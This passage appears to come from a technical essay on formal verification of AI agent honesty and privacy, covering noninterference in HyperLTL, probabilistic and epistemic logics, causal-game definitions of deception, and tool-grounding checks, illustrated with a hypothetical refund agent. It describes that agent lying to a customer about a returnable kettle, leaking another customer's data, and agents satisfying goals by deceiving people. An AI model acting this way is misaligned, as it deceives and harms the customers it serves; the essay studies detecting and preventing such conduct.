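∀π ∀π′ ((answer_π ↔ answer_π′) W ¬(own_π ↔ own_π′)).

*Own* stands for all the propositions about Ana's messages and records, and *answer* stands for those about what the agent tells her. The answers must match until something on Ana's side differs. A simpler rule, "if Ana's side matches throughout, the answers match throughout", would excuse many leaks in recorded conversations, because Ana will probably react differently to "two days" than to "five days", which makes the "if" part false.

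The shop can test the rule by running the agent twice on copies of the database that differ only in Ben's record. If the agent always answers identical input in the same way, one pair of runs with different answers proves a leak. Matching answers can't rule out a leak, however many pairs the shop tests. That requires model checking, in which an algorithm examines every run of a finite model of the system. Finkbeiner explains that this is always possible for HyperLTL, although each switch between "for every" and "for some" makes it exponentially harder. Both formulas above use only "for every", so they are among the easiest to check. Getting a finite model of how a language model behaves is harder.

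A gate that sees one conversation at a time can't enforce such a rule. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their rule language cannot express hyperproperties, such as noninterference between tool calls that run in parallel. A stricter rule about single runs may be good enough. If tool calls are the agent's only access to Ben's data, the shop can forbid the agent to open his record while serving Ana. But then the agent can't help Ana exchange a kettle that Ben bought for her as a gift.

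Comparing runs can also help with the faulty kettle. The shop could require the agent to give the same answer however much a return costs the shop, with the cost taking the place of Ben's data. The dishonest agent would fail this test if it accepted the return once returns cost nothing. The careless one would pass, but so would an agent that refuses out of habit. The test also works only if the agent has some information about the cost.

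### When the same question gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can differ even if nothing has leaked. The formulas above would count every such difference as a violation. Generalised noninterference allows for randomness. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2021), in *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties*, write it as follows for a system without public inputs, with h for the secret input:

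∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃ (G(h_π₁ ↔ h_π₃) ∧ G(o_π₂ ↔ o_π₃)).

For any two runs, there must be a third that combines the secrets of one with the outputs of the other. So any answer Ana might receive must be possible no matter what Ben's record contains.

Being possible is a weak requirement. Suppose the agent says "five days" with 99% probability if Ben has a dispute and 1% if he doesn't, and says "two days" the rest of the time. Both answers are always possible, so the formula is true. But if Ana thought a dispute was 50% likely, hearing "five days" raises her estimate to 99%.

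Beutner and Finkbeiner object instead that the third run can depend on the future. In their example, a scheduler has to pick one of two subprograms before it sees the next input. One leaks information if the input is odd, the other if it is even. For any input, one choice avoids the leak, so the formula is true, but a real scheduler can't know which one when it has to pick. Their own logic requires the scheduler to have a strategy that works without knowing the future.

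*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) introduces PHL, a logic for comparing probabilities. It quantifies over traces and also over schedulers, which make the choices that an MDP leaves open. PHL can express the requirement that Ana is equally likely to hear "five days" under any two schedulers that differ only in what they put in Ben's record.

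It can also express differential privacy, which tolerates small differences. If an answer has probability p with one version of the record and p′ with the other, differential privacy requires p − e^ε × p′ < δ, where ε and δ set the tolerance. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of refusing Ana's request if Ben has a dispute and a 20% chance if he doesn't. With δ = 0, the agent meets this requirement only if the shop sets ε above about 0.41.

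Dimitrova and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every MDP and every PHL formula, whether the MDP satisfies the formula. Their proof uses probabilistic Büchi automata, which read an infinite word and move between states at random. It was already known that no algorithm can always determine whether some word gives such an automaton a positive chance of accepting. They build an MDP in which the scheduler chooses the word and the random transitions simulate the automaton. A PHL formula then states that some scheduler has a positive chance of making the automaton accept and chooses the same word on every path, so that it can't react to the automaton's random moves. An algorithm that could check every such formula would therefore also solve the automaton problem.

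The problem becomes solvable if schedulers have no memory and make no random choices. For schedulers with memory, Dimitrova and colleagues offer two partial methods that cover some of the formulas. The first method can prove a requirement by showing that it holds even for schedulers given more information than they would really have. The second looks for counterexamples among schedulers with limited memory.

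A shop would more likely use statistics. It would need about 290 test conversations with each version of Ben's record to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 30% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level. These tests would cover only one question from Ana and one change to Ben's record.

### Training agents on a hyperproperty

*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL formulas as training objectives. In its main example, a firefighter must put out every fire on a small grid and a medic must reach every victim. The two must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell. The formula begins ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂, which means for every path of the firefighter there is a suitable path for the medic. The traces here are the paths of two agents acting at the same time.

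The method, HypRL, has three steps.

1. It replaces "there is a path for the medic" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's. Logicians call this Skolemisation.
2. It turns the rest of the formula into a number that measures how well a pair of paths satisfies it. The rule about distance, for example, scores 3 minus the distance between the agents. "And" and "always" take the minimum.
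3. It uses this number as the reward for an ordinary learning algorithm, which trains both agents together.

Training also shapes the firefighter's policy, so "every path" covers only the paths that policy produces. This is reasonable for teammates, but a privacy rule has to hold for whatever data Ben has, so the tester would have to set the contents of his record.

One set of tests used two robots that had to reach their goals without colliding. The table gives average steps and collisions after 1,000 training episodes on four maps.

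| Map | Ordinary learning | With a shield | With HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 steps, 0.19 collisions | 17.4 steps, 0 collisions | 7.6 steps, 0.25 collisions |
| Pentagon | 36.5 steps, 0.28 collisions | 75.2 steps, 0 collisions | 11.9 steps, 0.53 collisions |
| SUNY | 12.0 steps, 0.01 collisions | 11.5 steps, 0 collisions | 12.5 steps, 0 collisions |
| MIT | 41.3 steps, 0.20 collisions | 33.5 steps, 0 collisions | 23.2 steps, 0 collisions |

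HypRL found much shorter routes on three of the maps, but only the shield prevented collisions on all four. On ISR and Pentagon, the robots trained with HypRL collided more often than those with neither method, although the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

In the fire example, the medic trained with HypRL reached all the victims in about 144 steps on a nine-cell grid, compared with 787 steps for one trained on a hand-written reward. On a 25-cell grid, HypRL took about 8,060 steps, and the other method didn't succeed within 10,000. HypRL also did better at collecting treasure with a submarine and at matching strings on dominoes. Hsu and colleagues wrote most of the competing rewards themselves and reported the best of them, so a more skilled designer might narrow the gap.

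None of these experiments concerned confidentiality. To apply the idea to the refund agent, a designer could run two copies of each conversation with different versions of Ben's record and reward the agent when its answers match. The agent could earn this reward by giving everyone the same vague reply, so it would also need a reward for being helpful. Hsu and colleagues also assume that the learner can see the full state of the environment, but a refund agent can't see what the customer wants.

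### A lie as a change in beliefs

Epistemic logics have operators for knowledge and belief. Someone knows p if p is true in every situation they cannot distinguish from the actual one. So Ana knows that Ben has a dispute if he has one in every run that looks the same to her. Noninterference prevents her from learning this through the agent's answers.

Belief is defined similarly, by the situations that an agent considers possible. The actual situation need not be among them, so a belief can be false. HyperLTL and the usual temporal logic of knowledge can each express things that the other can't, but Finkbeiner notes that a more powerful logic related to HyperLTL covers both.

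Van Ditmarsch models a lie as an action that changes which situations the hearer considers possible. Let p mean "the kettle can't be returned". The kettle can be returned, and the dishonest agent a believes so, which van Ditmarsch writes as B_a ¬p. The customer b considers both p and ¬p possible. When the agent announces p, the customer discards every situation in which p is false. The customer now believes p (B_b p) and believes that the agent was sincere. The agent's own belief about the kettle doesn't change.

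The result is less obvious if the customer has already read the exception for faulty goods. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of hearer.

| Kind of hearer | Customer had no opinion | Customer believed the kettle could be returned |
|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | now believes it can't be returned | now has contradictory beliefs |
| Believes only what fits with earlier beliefs | now believes it can't be returned | keeps the earlier belief |
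| Revises earlier beliefs to fit the news | now believes it can't be returned | now believes it can't be returned |

A liar may not know whether the hearer will believe the lie, as one of van Ditmarsch's puzzles shows. Anne and Bill each have a natural number, and they know the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2, so she knows only that Bill has 1 or 3. She lies by saying, "I know your number." That could be true only if she had 0. If Bill has 1, he considers that possible and wrongly concludes she has 0. If he has 3, he knows she has 2 or 4, so he doesn't believe her.

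To use this logic, the shop would have to know what the customer considered possible before the reply and how the customer treats new information. It could ask, but asking "Did you know about the exception for faulty goods?" would reveal the exception. The model also grows very quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million situations, even without beliefs about other people's beliefs.

The careless kettle agent is awkward to represent in standard epistemic logic, where agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. An agent that believed both that faulty sale items can be returned and that this kettle was a faulty sale item would also believe that the kettle can be returned. To represent an agent that had the text in front of it but missed the exception, the modeller has to leave the exception out of the agent's beliefs, which assumes an answer to the shop's question of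 whether the agent had taken it in.

### Deception in causal games

Ward and co-authors define an agent's beliefs and intentions by what it would do in other circumstances. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate and test these definitions in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They describe a situation as a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs with arrows from causes to effects.

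- **Belief:** an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
- **Intention:** roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to choose another policy.
- **Deception:** S deceives T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

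In the first example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees which before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

If S always defends, T's best response is to attack only after a retreat. The table gives the payoffs for a weak S.

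| Choice of a weak S | T attacks only after a retreat | T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak S defends because 2 is more than 1. If T were certain not to attack, S would retreat instead, so S defends to prevent an attack. T acts as though S were strong and would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so T has a false belief that S doesn't share. All the conditions are met, so a weak S that defends deceives T.

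The definition also distinguishes the two kettle agents. The one that misread the rules believes its own statement, so it doesn't deceive the customer. The other acts on the knowledge that the kettle can be returned and refuses so that the customer will give up. If the customer were certain to give up anyway, this second agent would have no reason to prefer the false answer.

The test is less convincing for customers. A customer who believes the refusal, but wouldn't have bothered to return a cheap kettle anyway, would act the same way on learning the truth. By this definition they have no belief about the matter, so the agent hasn't deceived them, though most people would probably say that it has.

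Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents not to deceive. They compared two methods in the war game and a guessing game. In the guessing game, S knows which of three numbers is correct and sends T a message. T then bets on a number. S usually gains when T is right, but 10% of the time it gains more if T bets on a particular wrong number.

One method, called path-specific objectives, ignores S's influence on T during training. This removes S's reason to deceive, but also its reason to be informative. In the guessing game, S learned nothing because it could score only by influencing T. The other method is a shield that checks a whole policy instead of single actions. It starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts a better one only if that policy passes a test for deception in every possible setting of the game. Both methods prevented deception, and the shield found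 the best honest policy in both games.

These results show that the definition can be turned into a working test when everything about a game is known. One game has only two settings and the other has six. Each lasts a single step, T's policy is fixed, and anyone can work out the best policies by hand. For a refund agent, a designer would need to know the model's goal and how the customer would have acted if they had known the truth. The designer can rerun the model under altered conditions but can't do the same with the customer.

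Later research on language models, such as the work on belief misalignment, has relied on estimates instead of exhaustive checks.

### Satisfying a formula by deceiving someone

An agent can follow a temporal specification and still be dishonest. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives*, use such specifications to plan deception. A hypergame is a game in which the players have different ideas of what they are playing. Here, an agent tries to satisfy a temporal formula, and an adversary tries to stop it without knowing the formula. The adversary guesses the agent's current subgoal from its moves. The agent predicts how each move will affect that guess and chooses the moves that give it the best chance of satisfying the formula.

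Suppose a robot has to satisfy the formula F warehouse ("eventually reach the warehouse"), and a guard blocks whichever building the robot seems to be approaching. The robot can head for the garage until the guard goes there, then turn around. Its trace satisfies the formula because the formula places no condition on what the guard believes.

Li and colleagues have uses in defence and computer security in mind, where misleading an attacker may be acceptable. Misleading a customer is a different matter, but an agent with the objective "the customer eventually accepts the voucher" could satisfy it either by explaining the offer well or by hiding the option of a cash refund. Numerical rewards have the same problem, so switching to temporal logic doesn't avoid it.

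### Checking whether an answer comes from the tools

A simpler check ignores beliefs and asks whether the agent had a source for what it said. Besides the compliance scores used in training, Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule of this kind:

∀e ∈ ent(answer), e ∈ out(trace).

Every entity in the final answer, such as a name, file path or number, must appear in the output of some tool. A program extracts the entities by pattern matching.

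Three models had to locate particular functions and classes in 16 public Python projects by listing folders and reading files. The runs used either an ordinary prompt or one that told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, and they produced 1,917 usable traces. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then read each trace five times and judged whether the trace supported every claim in the answer.

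The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of traces, only slightly more than expected by chance. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. Two labellers that accepted answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, because both would reject most answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

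The percentages that Elkoussy and Perez report imply that only about 2.5% of the traces passed both the rule and the judge, so around 60% of the answers that the judge accepted had failed the rule. These figures don't support the "necessary" part of their conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient. Without human labels, it is hard to say whether the rule or the judge was wrong more often.

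The rule also accepts any answer that contains no entities, including a refusal. The stricter prompt made the two larger models pass more often, but most of the additional passes were refusals. The rule also rejects correct answers that a model gives from memory. With the ordinary prompt, about half of the larger models' answers were correct but failed the rule. Rejecting them may be right if the shop requires its agent to look things up.

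For the refund agent, such a rule would catch an invented order number, or the flight that Mistral described without searching for it. It would wrongly reject a correct total of 80 dollars if the tools had returned only the separate amounts of 50 and 30. "The kettle can't be returned" contains no number or identifier, so the rule would probably accept it from both kettle agents. It would also accept a reply that gave Ana the delivery date of a different order, if that date appeared anywhere in the tool output.

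### Testing what a model believes

In a consistency test, the tester asks the model about the same fact in several ways and compares the answers. The shop could copy the kettle conversation up to the refusal and continue the copy by asking the agent, "Can faulty sale items be returned?" If the agent answers no, it may have misread the rules or it may be keeping up the lie. If it answers yes, that doesn't prove that it lied, because the word "faulty" draws attention to the exception and a careless agent might notice it only then.

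Asking in a fresh conversation avoids some of this, but the shop's prompt may have changed what the model believed, so the answer may reflect a different belief.

The classifiers of Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues read a model's internal activations, so they can be used even when the model refuses to answer. A shop could use such a classifier as a labeller for "the agent believes this statement is false", which is one of the conditions in the epistemic and causal definitions. The shop would still need another way to establish the agent's intention and the customer's belief.

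Even an accurate classifier would produce many false alarms, because most replies are honest. In the earlier invented example, 10 of 1,000 replies contained deliberate falsehoods. A classifier that detected 90% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the other replies would flag 9 of the 10 and about 20 honest replies. Staff could easily read those 29 conversations and dismiss the false alarms, but if the shop used each flag as a penalty in training, about two thirds of the penalties would fall on replies that contained no deliberate falsehood.
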